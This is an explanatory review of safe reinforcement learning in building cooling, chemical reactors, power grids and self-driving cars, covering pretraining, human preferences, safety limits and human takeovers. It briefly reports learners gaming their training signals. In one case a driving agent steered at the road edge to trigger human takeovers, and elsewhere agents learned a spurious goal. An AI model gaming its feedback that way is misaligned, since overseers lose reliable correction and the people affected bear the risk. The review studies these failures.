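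An agent can learn the wrong goal even when its reward is correct. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) mentions a video game in which the coin was always on the right. Agents rewarded for getting the coin could learn to run to the right instead. Both a controller's reward model and its finished policy therefore need testing in unfamiliar situations.

### Would imagined edge cases help?

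Kaufmann and colleagues expect synthesised clips of rare events to make reward models more robust. For example, if people saw a synthesised clip of the feeding robot moving the spoon behind the person's head, they would reject it, and the reward model would have to change. Tien and colleagues also stress varied data and further questions during learning.

Research on language models offers some support. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) adds synthetic pairs of texts to the training comparisons. Some pairs differ only in a quality that matters, while others differ only in irrelevant ways and are labelled as ties. The resulting reward models improved average accuracy on a standard test by up to 5.4%. But rewriting a text is much easier than generating a realistic video of a failing chiller, because the video has to obey the plant's physics.

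In control tasks, the trap experiment by Reddy and colleagues comes close to isolating the effect. But its software used the map's true dynamics, so the result doesn't show that a learned world model can generate useful edge cases.

A fuller test would train three reward models from the same recordings, with the same number of human answers for each. The first would learn from recorded clips only, the second from recorded clips and ordinary imagined ones, and the third from recorded clips and imagined rare events. Comparing the last two would separate the value of rare events from the value of imagined data in general. The researchers would then train a controller on each reward model and count its violations under faults missing from the recordings, such as a broken fan. Testing the reward models' accuracy on more comparisons would not be enough, because that accuracy was a poor predictor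 of whether Tien and colleagues' robots succeeded.

### Broad pretraining and narrow fine-tuning

Pretraining on varied data could help a controller recognise unfamiliar conditions. The robot experiments by Kwon and colleagues fit this idea, because the shield with the pretrained dynamics model reduced violations even without the training penalty. However, they did not test the shield without pretraining, so the benefit could come from checking actions rather than from the varied data.

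Other results suggest that broad pretraining is not enough. Every method in Hwang and colleagues' comparison used the same pretrained language model, including those that did worse after the colours changed. Pretraining a reward model to predict motion may not remove irrelevant measurements either. Predicting where an arm will go requires its joint angles and speeds, so such a model would probably keep the measurements that misled Tien and colleagues' reaching robot.

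Fine-tuning on one machine could weaken any robustness gained from pretraining. Suppose a cooling policy trains on fifty simulated buildings, then in a real one for six months of mild weather. Each update improves how the policy handles mild weather, but nothing checks how it affects the policy's response to a heatwave. Saunders and colleagues' Pong agent seems to have forgotten a danger in this way.

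Further training can also correct errors from pretraining. The air hockey robot with the ATACOM safety layer regained much of its performance by learning on the real machine, and SOOPER stayed within its limits while learning under changed dynamics. But neither result shows whether the adapted policies could still handle their earlier conditions.

One precaution is to freeze the pretrained part of the model. Kwon and colleagues kept their robots' basic movement patterns fixed and adjusted only how they were mixed, so data from one robot could not erase what the model had learned about others. But a frozen model can't learn a new pattern. If all its patterns come from chillers that were working normally, mixing them may not be enough to describe a chiller that has shut down.

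Engineers can measure how much robustness a policy loses in fine-tuning by counting its violations in the same simulated faults and heatwaves before and after. Running the same tests on a policy trained only on the one building would show whether the fine-tuned policy kept any benefit from its broad pretraining.

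## What has been shown in buildings, process plants and power grids?

Most tests of learning controllers on real infrastructure have taken place in buildings. Su, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems*, found that researchers rarely train controllers on real energy systems, and that the exceptions are mainly in low-risk settings such as building energy management. Even in buildings, most applications have run in simulation, according to Guo, Ham and colleagues, in *Designing reinforcement learning algorithms for building HVAC control*. (HVAC stands for heating, ventilation and air conditioning.)

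Mistakes in a building can still be serious. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Tropical Air Free-Cooled Data Center Control* (2020) warns that trial and error could overheat a data centre and shut down its servers. Its controller therefore trains first in a model fitted to the data centre's records.

### Four controllers in real buildings

*Gnu-RL* (Chen, Cai and Bergés, 2019) describes an early test of pretraining in a real conference room. The controller first learned to imitate an existing controller from its records. It then took over the room's cooling for three weeks and kept learning.

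*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) reports tests of BCOOLER, a system developed by DeepMind and Google, on two chiller plants, which make cold water for air conditioning. One served a university campus, and the other a building with shops, flats and a clinic. BCOOLER and the existing controller ran each plant on alternate days for three months.

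*Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes work in a commercial data centre. Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy only on recorded data, so the policy does not explore while it learns.

The fourth test took place in an occupied house in Indiana. Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues planned to use Gnu-RL but found it unworkable, so they used a modified version called Ibex-RL, which adjusted a heat pump's thermostat every hour for a month in winter (*Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, 2025).

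| Site | Time in control | Learned first from | Energy saved | Safety or comfort result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference room (Gnu-RL) | 3 weeks | The existing controller's records | 16.7% of cooling demand | Kept closer to the set temperature than the existing controller |
| Two chiller plants (BCOOLER) | 3 months each, on alternate days | The existing controller's records | 9% and 13% | At one site, met its limits about as often as the existing controller |
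| Data centre (offline learning) | 2,000 hours in total | Recorded data | 14–21% | No violations |
| Occupied house (Ibex-RL) | 1 month | The existing controller's records | 20.9% | Three reports of discomfort |

The energy figures are not evidence of safety, because the easiest way to save energy is to provide less heating or cooling. The last column is more useful, but its entries use different measures and cover different amounts of operation.

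Zhan and colleagues' 2,000 hours without a violation are a good record, but they can't rule out rare failures. If violations occurred independently and at a steady rate, a controller that averaged one every 670 hours, or about 13 a year, would still have a 5% chance of completing 2,000 hours without any. The policy was also trained on recordings, so the result provides little evidence about exploration on a live system.

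Other reviewers are cautious about this field. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the BCOOLER tests as two live experiments rather than a broad, lasting rollout. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) concludes that evidence from deployments has not kept up with the sophistication of the algorithms. An older and larger claim, a 40% cut in Google's cooling energy, is harder to use as evidence because critics objected to its lack of peer review and reproducibility, as *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes.

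### What a plant's records leave out

Collecting records of normal operation is safe, but Luo and colleagues found that such records can be poor pretraining data. They had less than a year of records from the existing controller, which followed fixed rules and so often made the same choices.

If a plant has always run two water pumps, its records can't show how much electricity it would use with one or three. A network trained on those records can still predict tomorrow's electricity use accurately from the weather and the cooling load, as long as the plant keeps following the old rules. This happened with BCOOLER. Its network predicted well, but its predictions often didn't depend on the actions at all, which made it useless for choosing between them.

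Ordinary accuracy tests didn't reveal the problem, so Luo and colleagues tested how the network responded to changes. For example, they took a recorded situation, raised or lowered a chiller's temperature setting by half a degree Fahrenheit, and checked whether the predicted energy use changed by the right amount. They derived the expected answers for a few dozen such relationships from engineers' knowledge and careful analysis of the records. They then chose which new networks to deploy mainly by their average error on these tests, even when that meant accepting a larger ordinary prediction error.

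Giving the network fewer, better-chosen measurements helped, but it still didn't learn some important relationships, such as how the number of pumps affects total energy use. Luo and colleagues then stopped training on the old controller's records and used only data from BCOOLER's own operation, although they had about ten times as much of the old data. The useful data therefore came from trying varied actions on the real plant, which pretraining is supposed to reduce. They relied on engineering judgement here, because the live tests were too short to measure the effect of each change separately.

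*Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (2026) describes the same lack of variety in data centre records. It proposes building known physical laws into the learned model, which limits how the model can be wrong about situations the records don't cover.

Mulayim and colleagues used this approach in the house, requiring Ibex-RL's model to obey a simple heat-flow equation. It learned from records of November 2023, when the thermostat setting had hardly changed. Learning how a house responds to heating requires varied temperatures, but the researchers knowingly gave priority to copying the existing controller, which requires records of its usual behaviour.

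Ibex-RL chose its actions by weighing energy use against the difference between the actual and desired temperatures, and it learned both weights from the records. After pretraining, the weight on the temperature difference was close to zero. The house got quite cold on the first day, and an occupant reported discomfort on the second. Learning on the real system raised this weight to about one within the first day, so the controller gave comfort more priority.

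The physical equation did not prevent every error. During the month, the controller's estimate of solar heating became negative, so its model predicted that sunshine would cool the house. Mulayim and colleagues think the equation still kept the controller's behaviour reasonable.

The number of violations in this house also depends on how they are counted. Ibex-RL always took the action it estimated to be best and never tried one just to learn from it. The cold first day came from poor pretraining. Because it was not unsafe exploration in the strict sense, a count limited to exploratory actions would leave it out.

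### Savings from a colder house

Mulayim and colleagues compared Ibex-RL with a conventional planning controller, which they had tested in the same house two years earlier. Both controllers planned with a model of the house, but the conventional controller's model stayed fixed. The baseline was the heat pump's normal operation.

| | Baseline | Planning controller | Ibex-RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average indoor temperature | 19.9 °C | 19.1 °C | 18.3 °C |
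| Energy saved | – | 18.1% | 20.9% |
| Energy saved, allowing for indoor temperature | – | 11.3% | 8.0% |
| People expected to be uncomfortable | 7.3% | 9.9% | 13.5% |

Occupants preferred 19.5 °C on average, and practitioners usually accept up to 10% of people being uncomfortable. Adjusting for the colder rooms removed more than half of Ibex-RL's apparent saving. The remaining difference between the two controllers was not statistically significant, and they were tested in different winters.

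Two of the three discomfort reports came when both the thermostat setting and the room were at 18 °C, the temperature the occupants had asked for at that time. A controller can thus meet a written target and still leave people uncomfortable. Human feedback might fill this gap, but in this test the reports were used only to measure comfort, not to train the controller.

A fixed rule prevented either controller from setting the thermostat below 17 °C, and the heat pump's own controls still ran the equipment. These protections limited how cold the house could get but did not ensure that it was warm enough for comfort.

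Sensor or internet failures interrupted Ibex-RL five times and kept it out of action for about seven days. If a command is lost but the software records it as carried out, the controller learns from an action that was never taken. Mulayim and colleagues recommend reading the setting back from the thermostat before using the data for training. Without such a check, a network fault can make a learning controller's decisions worse even after the connection returns, whereas a fixed controller would recover as soon as the connection did.

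There is little other evidence from homes. Mulayim and colleagues knew of only four earlier field studies, with a total of 43 days of testing.

### Eighty-three limits on a chiller plant

The BCOOLER tests provide the most detailed account of a controller exploring on real infrastructure. Every five minutes, the software generated about 100,000 possible combinations of plant settings, such as water temperatures and the number of pumps. It generated only combinations that satisfied 59 limits on the settings themselves, so it could not break those limits.

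Another 24 limits applied to measurements, such as the temperature of the chilled water. BCOOLER could only predict whether an action would respect these. It used ten networks and allowed an action only if

average prediction + standard deviation of the predictions ≤ limit

Suppose the water must stay at or below 45 °F (7.2 °C). If the networks' average prediction for an action is 44.4 °F and the standard deviation is 0.3 °F, adding the two gives 44.7 °F and the action passes. If the networks disagree more and the standard deviation is 0.9 °F, the total is 45.3 °F and BCOOLER rejects the action. For lower limits, BCOOLER subtracts the standard deviation instead.

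BCOOLER usually chose the remaining action with the lowest predicted energy use, after adding a penalty for uncertainty. In 5% of cases, or about 14 times a day, it explored by choosing at random, with better odds for actions that had low predicted energy use or uncertain predictions. Exploratory actions had to pass the same cautious check as other actions, much as in SOOPER.

The networks predicted only 15 minutes ahead, which is too short for some decisions, such as how many chillers to run. To protect the chillers, the plant must not switch them on or off more than once every two hours, so a mistake can last a long time. Engineers wrote a separate rule for this decision.

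BCOOLER could take over from the existing controller only after an operator switched it on. Control returned automatically to the existing controller if BCOOLER broke a limit by more than a tolerated amount or found no permitted action. Engineers could also switch back at any time, and BCOOLER then stayed off until someone switched it on again by hand. The building's management system also checked each command and could change it.

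Luo and colleagues report that at one site, BCOOLER met the 24 measured limits most of the time, about as often as the existing controller did. The comparison is fair because the two controllers ran on alternating days, with similar weather and demand. The result suggests that a plant can allow occasional exploration under strict checks without becoming noticeably less safe. However, the two controllers' violations may not have been equally serious, and some limits were so tight that both controllers broke them.

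The tests can't show how much pretraining contributed. There was no version of BCOOLER without it, and the later versions no longer trained on the old records. The checks, the fallback and the engineers' rules are a more likely explanation for the safety results.

Writing the limits was one of the hardest parts. Luo and colleagues found that a plant manager could easily judge whether a situation was acceptable but struggled to list every rule in advance. Some rules contradicted each other and left BCOOLER with no permitted action. Others banned actions that the existing controller took routinely. The engineers discovered these mistakes during operation and corrected them with the plant's staff.

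Learning limits from labelled examples could help with this, because labelling requires the same judgements that the managers found easy. Luo and colleagues mention direct human feedback as future work.

BCOOLER also tended to run the system right at its limits. In some cases, a chiller's own thermometer read 2 °F higher than the one in the main supply pipe. BCOOLER then saved energy by setting the chiller to 47 °F, which brought the supply water to exactly its limit of 45 °F. But if someone recalibrated the chiller's thermometer, the same setting could make the water 2 °F too warm until the networks had learned the new calibration.

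### A penicillin reactor trained on an expert's preferences

Direct tests of human feedback in industrial control are rare. Gerold, Brandner and Lucia (2026) tested it on a simulated reactor in which microorganisms make penicillin, in *Enhancing Control in Chemical Processes using Reinforcement from Human Feedback*. The controller decides how quickly to feed the microorganisms. More microorganisms produce penicillin faster, but their concentration must stay below 3.7 moles per litre so that they get enough oxygen.

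The starting policy was a network trained to imitate a conventional planning controller. Gerold and colleagues limited its training data to 25,000 examples so that the policy would have room to improve. They then collected 2,133 comparisons between ten-minute clips of the reactor's behaviour.

A process expert made some of these comparisons, and a program made others using rules based on the expert's earlier choices. The program ranked a clip that broke the concentration limit below one that didn't, and counted two clips that both broke it as a tie. The expert judged the cases the rules didn't settle, such as whether to prefer more penicillin now or more microorganisms to make it later. Much of the safety information therefore came from a limit engineers had already written down.

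The researchers trained 25 policies on each version of the reward and reported the best three. They tested each policy on 100 simulated batches of 150 minutes, or 15,000 one-minute steps in total. The score mainly measures penicillin production and doesn't penalize violations.

| Policy | Best score | Violations by each of the best three |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional planning controller | 116.2 | 0 (one policy) |
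| Starting policy | 96.4 | 3 (one policy) |
| Hand-written reward | 108.9 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Preferences | 106.8 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Hand-written reward plus preferences | 110.1 | 0, 0, 0 |

Preferences improved the starting policy and removed its few violations, but so did the hand-written reward. Of the three rewards, the combined one produced the best single policy, but only by a small margin. Averaged over the best three policies for each reward, the hand-written reward was slightly ahead (106.3 against 105.1).

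The length of the clips had a larger effect on safety. The next table shows policies trained on preferences alone.

| Clips | Best score | Violations by each of the best three |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 101.7 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 10 minutes | 106.8 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 20 minutes | 111.5 | 283, 171, 0 |
| All three lengths | 108.4 | 0, 0, 0 |

If the process breaks the limit for one minute of a 20-minute clip, the label applies to the whole clip, and the minute that caused it is hard for the reward model to identify. Short clips locate the limit more precisely, but they don't show how production develops, so policies trained on them made less penicillin. Training on the mixture of clip lengths gave good production without violations.

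Gerold and colleagues also trained the policy directly on the comparisons, without a reward model. This method moves the policy towards the actions in preferred clips and away from those in rejected ones. Its best policy scored 112.2, more than any policy trained with a reward model, but it broke the concentration limit in 1,857 of the 15,000 steps (12%). Another of the method's three best policies broke the limit in 4,376 steps (29%). The policies settled above the limit by less than 1% on average.

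Whether such small excesses matter depends on how much margin the engineers built into the limit. They show that a policy can follow an expert's preferences closely and still exceed a limit, because when the best operating point is right beside the limit, small errors are enough to cross it.

These counts cover finished policies in simulation. Each policy trained for 500,000 steps, equivalent to 347 days of continuous operation in a real reactor, and the paper doesn't count the violations during training. Some policies learned to overfeed the microorganisms, so the researchers added clips of this behaviour to the comparisons to teach the reward model to score it lower. In a real plant, each clip would have come from a badly run batch.

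The conventional controller also outperformed every learned policy, and it stayed within the limit. Gerold and colleagues argue for learning in processes too complex for such a controller to calculate its plans in time. The penicillin reactor is simple enough for the controller to keep up, so it is a convenient test but does not show that learning is needed.

### Voltage, dispatch and frequency

*A Critical Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Techniques in Smart Grid Applications* (Bui, Das and colleagues, 2024) sorts grid research by task. In local distribution networks, the tasks are voltage control, economic dispatch (deciding how much power each source should supply) and restoring supply after a failure. For large generators and transmission lines, they are frequency regulation, stability and dispatch. The review has no separate category for topology control (switching lines in and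 out to redirect power).

Su and colleagues explain why learning is harder on a grid than in most buildings. It is easy to stop a policy from setting a generator's output above its capacity, but much harder to keep the resulting voltages and power flows safe across the whole network, because they depend on each other in complicated ways. Most of these limits must also hold at every instant.

Some researchers relax the limits into an average so that they can use standard methods. One voltage controller that Su and colleagues describe used the cost

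sum over all nodes of max(|v − 1| − 0.05, 0)

where a node is a connection point in the network and v is its voltage as a fraction of the normal value. Voltages within 5% of normal cost nothing. A node at 0.93 costs 0.02, and a node at 0.85 costs 0.10. Five nodes at 0.93 therefore cost the same as one at 0.85, even though the single low voltage might do more damage. The controller used the Lagrangian method to keep this cost down, which encourages safe voltages but can't guarantee them.

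Other methods check or correct each action, for instance with a safety layer. Su and colleagues warn that these methods' guarantees may also fail on a real grid because of the sim-to-real gap and uncertain demand and renewable generation.

Some safe learning methods need pretraining in a simulator because they can't enforce limits early in training. According to Su and colleagues, most grid research is done in simulators anyway, based on physical models or recorded data. The results are therefore mainly evidence about simulated grids, and they don't show how many violations a pretrained policy would cause if it continued to learn on a live grid.

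Learning from human preferences is not a standard approach in this research, though individual studies may have used it. Su and colleagues divide safe learning into eight families of methods, including the Lagrangian method, shields and safety layers, and none of them is based on human comparisons. The five algorithms that Bui and colleagues single out as the most prominent in grid applications are not based on them either.

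One reason may be that grid engineers can already write down many safety limits. If a rule requires voltages to stay within 5% of normal, a person watching a voltage chart adds little. Human preferences might be more useful for choosing between acceptable outcomes, such as which customers should reduce their demand first.

### Why a house tolerates errors that a grid doesn't

Mulayim and colleagues' measurements make it possible to estimate how long a house takes to become too cold. Their model for the planning controller can be written as

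C × (change in T per hour) = (T_wall − T) / R_wall + (T_out − T) / R_out + heating

where T is the indoor temperature, T_wall is the temperature of the walls and other solid parts, and T_out is the temperature outside. C is the heat needed to warm the house by one degree, 6.5 kilowatt-hours. The two R values measure resistance to heat flow, 1.06 and 2.04 degrees per kilowatt. (The full model also includes heat from sunshine, people and appliances.)

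Suppose the controller wrongly turns the heating off when it is 20 °C inside and −11 °C outside. The walls, at 20.6 °C, supply about 0.6 kilowatts, while the house loses about 15 kilowatts to the outdoors. The indoor temperature falls by about 2 °C in the first hour and takes just over an hour and a half to reach 17 °C. Ibex-RL made a new decision every hour, so its next decision could correct the mistake before then, as could a simple rule or an occupant.

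A power grid leaves much less time to respond, because generation has to match consumption from moment to moment and the energy stored in spinning generators covers a large mismatch for only a few seconds. Voltages respond almost immediately to changes in power flow. If voltages move too far, protective equipment may disconnect a line or a generator, which shifts the load to other equipment and can spread the failure.

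A few minutes of unsafe control might cool a house by a fraction of a degree, but could cause a blackout on a power grid. A limit on average safety violations may therefore suit comfort in a building, but it is a poor way to protect grid stability.

The distinction depends on the task as well as the type of system. Su and colleagues note that brief deviations can be acceptable in storage planning and load scheduling if the long-term average stays safe. For such tasks, a learned controller could make the slow decisions while conventional equipment handles the fast ones, much as Ibex-RL chose a temperature and left the manufacturer's controls to run the heat pump. Some thermal systems, however, leave little room for error. A data centre produces so much heat that its servers may shut down long before a house would become uncomfortable.

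A disadvantage of slow systems is that mistakes take longer to appear, so a controller can make several bad decisions before a measurement crosses its limit. BCOOLER addressed this problem by using a separate rule to switch chillers, rather than leaving that slow decision to a network that predicted only 15 minutes ahead.

### When many operators use AI

All the tests above examine one controller at a time, but many organisations share a power grid. RAND, an American research organisation, ran thousands of simulations of a grid while increasing the number of operators that used AI. The grid performed well at first, but its overall performance began to decline once enough operators had AI.

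RAND's explanation is that operators with AI chose from a much wider range of options, and that operators without it struggled to understand these unexpected decisions and respond as the grid's performance began to fluctuate. Each AI system may have made sensible choices for its own operator, but together those choices made the grid harder for other operators to manage.

The same organisation also modelled a very cold week in Europe in which AI adjusted heating and cooling in commercial and industrial buildings to use less energy. In the model, energy reserves more than doubled and average costs fell by around 10%. Controllers like those in the building tests could therefore help a grid under strain, although wider use of AI by grid operators might create new problems.

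The simulations concern AI in general, so they are not direct evidence about reinforcement learning, but they do point to a weakness in pretraining. A policy trained in a simulator learns to work with the simulated operators around it. If the real operators later install learning controllers, their behaviour changes, and the policy faces conditions that its training didn't cover. Testing the policy alone would not reveal this problem. Researchers would have to run different numbers of learning controllers on the same simulated grid and count the overvoltages, overloaded lines and outages for each number.

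## What has been shown in vehicles and legged robots?

An untrained policy can drive a car into a kerb or tip over a legged robot within seconds, which leaves much less time to correct a mistake than in a house, where it takes over an hour to become too cold with the heating off. Developers of both cars and legged robots therefore do most of the trial and error in simulation. A few research groups have also let real machines learn while moving, and some of these groups counted falls, resets or human takeovers.

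### Copying drivers, then practising in simulation

Developers usually train a driving policy in two stages. First, the network learns to imitate recorded human driving, which involves no exploration because the recordings already exist. *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026) explains that this isn't enough because, once the network is driving, its own small errors take it into situations that the recordings don't cover. If the car drifts half a metre towards the kerb, the network may have been trained on few examples of how to steer back, and its next error is likely to be larger.

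In the second stage, the policy drives in a simulator, where it experiences the results of its own errors. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, gave an early large-scale demonstration of what this adds. They used more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco, cut into ten-second scenes, and trained one policy on both goals at once:

maximise expected total reward + λ × log-probability of the human driver's actions

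Here λ is the weight on imitation, not the Lagrangian penalty. Imitation already teaches normal driving, so the reward only has to penalize danger. The reward is zero while the car is at least a metre from other vehicles and from the edge of the road. A car that passes a parked van at 0.4 metres loses 0.6, and it loses another 0.5 if it is also half a metre from the road edge.

Lu and colleagues trained a classifier to find hard scenes by predicting where an existing planner would have a collision or a near miss. The table shows how often each of four policies hit something or left the road in simulation after training. All four were trained on the hardest 10% of scenes.

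| Training | Failures, hardest 1% | Failures, hardest 10% | Failures, all scenes | Distance covered, relative to the human driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation from recordings | 5.8% | 3.5% | 3.6% | 98% |
| Imitation with practice in the simulator | 4.2% | 2.6% | 2.5% | 97% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 4.3% | 4.1% | 5.6% | 71% |
| Imitation and reinforcement learning | 2.6% | 2.0% | 2.8% | 88% |

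In the hardest scenes, the combined policy failed 38% less often than the better imitation method. Across all scenes, it had no advantage and covered less distance. This fits Lu and colleagues' explanation that recordings are enough to teach ordinary driving but contain few dangerous moments, so an explicit penalty for danger helps most in those moments.

The simulator also distorts these failure rates because other vehicles replayed their recorded movements and could not react to the car. Of the 40 combined-policy failures that the researchers classified by cause, 15 were collisions in which a replayed vehicle drove into the car because it was no longer where the human driver had been. The better imitation method had 6 such collisions among 40 failures. Many real drivers would have braked, so the combined policy may be safer than its failure rate suggests. But replayed traffic also can't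 show how people would respond to a car that drives unlike a human.

### Better simulators for driving

The two-stage sequence is still in use. *AXE* (2026) describes a policy that is first trained on real driving logs and then in a simulator that reconstructs streets as three-dimensional scenes. The episode ends when the vehicle crashes or leaves the road.

In an experiment with openpilot, an open-source driving system, *Lao Siji* (2026) compares a policy trained only on recordings with one that also practised in reconstructed scenes. Across 433 test scenes, practice helped most in turns. The number of scenes in which the car left its route in a turn fell from 21 to 3, and the number that ended off the road fell from 14 to 6.

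In the same project, by contrast, a longer period of imitation brought the car's planned path closer to the human path than related versions did, but it also added the most scenes that scored zero because the car was at fault. *ReCogDrive* (2025) likewise found that a planner could match expert paths closely and still often collide or leave the road. How well a policy imitates people is therefore a poor measure of its safety, much as accuracy on held-out comparisons was for reward models.

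Replayed traffic remains a problem because it doesn't react to the car being trained. In the *Lao Siji* project, researchers tried making the car stop exactly where the human driver had, and for as long. This did not clearly help, because a car that set off slightly late could be hit from behind by a replayed vehicle. A policy trained under such conditions may learn to avoid delays that real drivers would allow for.

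*PerlAD* (2026) replaces the replayed traffic with a prediction model that makes other road users respond to the car's plan. It also represents the scene as positions and shapes instead of camera images, which reduces the computation needed for training and avoids differences between rendered and real images. Its driving score on a standard simulated test was 10.29% higher than that of the previous reinforcement learning method.

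Another approach is *self-play*, in which copies of a policy share the road and learn from each other's behaviour. In *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026), the policy trained this way collided at an average speed of 1.95 metres per second, compared with 5.27 for the same kind of network trained by imitation. A collision at the higher speed has about seven times the kinetic energy. The imitation-trained policy did better in the most extreme category of test scenes, which the researchers attribute to its less safe driving style. The self-play policy gave way to other vehicles and often got stuck.

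A learned world model can also simulate the traffic. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) reports that training in such a model lowered the collision rate and raised the share of scenes completed. Training and testing both took place in simulation, so the result doesn't show whether the model simulates dangerous human behaviour accurately. A car trained in a model where other drivers always brake would learn to pull out in front of them.

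### Driving models tuned on preferences

Reinforcement learning for driving still depends heavily on hand-designed rewards, and training is often unstable, according to *Efficient Multi-Modal Planning with Reward-Guided Preference Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (2026). Several groups have therefore tried to improve imitation-trained policies with preferences. Much of this work has had aims other than safety, but it should still make the policies safer if people dislike dangerous driving.

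TrajHF, the method in *Learning Personalized Driving Styles via Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), adapts a pretrained model to human preferences about driving style. It keeps an imitation term in training so that the model doesn't lose its earlier abilities. *DriveDPO* (2025) criticises TrajHF for not explicitly considering safety, and tunes its model to favour safer paths. If training doesn't account for safety, a car adapted to a passenger who likes brisk driving could learn to leave smaller gaps to other vehicles.

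*VL-DPO* (2026) raised a driving model's ratings without showing that the model had become safer. The researchers first trained an existing model to imitate the path that human raters had scored highest in each scene. This raised its average rating from 7.08 to 7.86 and brought its paths slightly closer to human ones. They then tuned it on preferences that a vision-language model had helped to produce. In an example from the paper, the original model drove conservatively and the tuned one drove more efficiently and more like a human. That may be an improvement, but neither the ratings nor the distance from human paths measures collisions. A rater may also prefer a confident manoeuvre that is safe in the recorded scene but leaves no room for another driver's mistake.

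PbCRL's highway test did measure safety directly, but its feedback came from a program with access to the true cost rather than from people. These driving results therefore provide little evidence that human preferences reduce violations. They provide even less evidence about unsafe exploration, because the models were tuned on recorded scenes, where no vehicle drives the unsafe paths a model produces.

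### A person takes over while the car learns

Human takeovers are more directly relevant to unsafe exploration. In *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization* (Li, Peng and Zhou, 2022), the learner drove in a simulator while a person sat at a steering wheel and pedals, ready to take control. The method, HACO, receives no reward from the simulator. It learns to assign higher values to the person's actions than to the actions they replaced, and to avoid takeovers.

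Takeovers can teach the wrong lesson. Without a penalty for needing help, the learner drove straight at the edge of the road, because this made the person take over and produce highly valued actions. With a fixed penalty for every takeover, it learned not to move at all. HACO instead uses

penalty = 1 − cosine similarity between the learner's action and the person's

and applies it only at the first step of a takeover. Cosine similarity is 1 for actions in the same direction and −1 for opposite ones. If the person brakes in a straight line and the learner was accelerating in a straight line, the penalty is 2. If the learner was already braking gently, the penalty is 0. This matters because people react late, and the learner may have started to correct its mistake by the time they take over.

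The table compares HACO with standard methods. Violations are collisions with vehicles or obstacles. The rates per 1,000 steps are calculated from the totals. SAC, like PPO, is a standard learning algorithm. In the "penalty" versions, each collision reduces the reward by a fixed amount.

| Method | Training steps | Violations in training | Violations per 1,000 steps | Successful test drives | Violations per test drive |
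|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HACO | 30,000 | 30 | 1.0 | 83% | 0.79 |
| SAC, penalty | 1,000,000 | 2,768 | 2.8 | 82% | 0.73 |
| SAC, Lagrangian | 1,000,000 | 1,840 | 1.8 | 73% | 0.72 |
| PPO, penalty | 1,000,000 | 24,340 | 24.3 | 69% | 3.41 |

HACO had about 92 times fewer violations than SAC with a penalty and reached the same success rate. Most of that difference comes from HACO needing 33 times fewer training steps, since its violation rate per step was only about 2.8 times lower. The smaller total is still a real benefit, because on a road the number of collisions before the car can drive is what matters. The comparison per step is also slightly unfair to HACO, because SAC's average includes long periods late in training, when its policy was better.

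The finished HACO policy was no safer than the SAC policies. Li and colleagues also found that it drove cautiously and often gave way at junctions, probably because the human supervisor usually slowed the car when rescuing it. The supervisor spent about 50 minutes on the task and controlled the car for 27% of the steps.

*From Learning to Mastery* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced a successor called H-DSAC. In the same simulator, H-DSAC had 32 collisions in 50,000 training steps, while a person driving alone for the same number of steps had 23. If the two runs were equally difficult, only about nine of the 32 collisions can be attributed to letting an untrained network drive. The human-only run is the most useful baseline in these driving studies because it separates the danger of exploration from the danger of driving in that simulator at all.

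The researchers then let H-DSAC learn in a real vehicle on the campus roads of Tianjin University, among pedestrians, cyclists and cars. The driving policy started from random settings, and a person could take over with a button, the wheel or the pedals. Takeovers were frequent in the first 10,000 steps, or about 17 minutes. They then became less frequent, but increased again at around 50,000 steps, when the researchers introduced more traffic. After 80,000 steps, the vehicle could finish its route without help. It later drove a second route that it had not trained on.

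Training took 100,000 steps at ten steps per second, which is 2.8 hours of driving, although the paper reports about two hours. Li and colleagues plot the takeover rate but don't count collisions, near misses or lane departures. The experiment shows that a person can supervise an untrained driving policy on a quiet campus, but it doesn't establish how safe this is.

Supervision would be harder at higher speeds. If the driver needed 0.8 seconds to judge a situation, as the overseer in the Pong experiment did, a car at 5 metres per second would travel 4 metres before the takeover began. At 25 metres per second, it would travel 20 metres.

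Late takeovers also affect what a car learns. If a person corrects a mistake two seconds late, the recording contains two seconds of the mistake followed by the correction, and a network that imitates it may learn both. *Improving While Deployed* (2026), which uses data from people who took over from driving models already in use, therefore creates versions of the recordings in which the correction starts earlier. *Risk-Aware Human-in-the-Loop Framework with Adaptive Intrusion Response for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) penalises violations and takeovers, and makes the learner revisit risky moments more often.

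### Why driverless taxi records answer a different question

Crash records from commercial driverless services cover far more distance than any of these experiments, but they describe released software. If a company trains and tests a new version before installing it in its cars, the cars don't try uncertain actions on the road in order to learn. A low crash rate can then show that the finished system drives safely on the roads where it operates, but not that a car could safely learn there.

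We also can't tell from the records which part of the training accounts for the results. A driverless service may depend on detailed maps, hand-written rules, remote assistance and a limited service area, as well as on a learned policy. Several members of Lu's team worked at Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, but they tested their paper's method only in simulation. Its failure rates therefore don't apply to Waymo's taxis, and the taxis' record isn't evidence that the method works.

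A software update also weakens the evidence from miles driven before it. If a company retrains its driving policy on human takeovers, the new version might handle those situations better but lose the ability to handle others. Its crashes therefore need to be counted separately, even though the cars and streets are the same.

### What a fall costs

Legged robots usually learn to walk in simulation, where they can fall thousands of times without damage. Engineers use domain randomisation to prepare the policy before transferring it to the real robot. *Opening the Sim-to-Real Door for Humanoid Pixel-to-Action Policy Transfer* (2025) describes one such robot, a humanoid that handles doors using camera images. Its policy first imitates another policy, then improves through reinforcement learning in simulation, and runs on the real robot without further training. Any falls after the transfer are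 therefore failures of a finished policy, not unsafe exploration.

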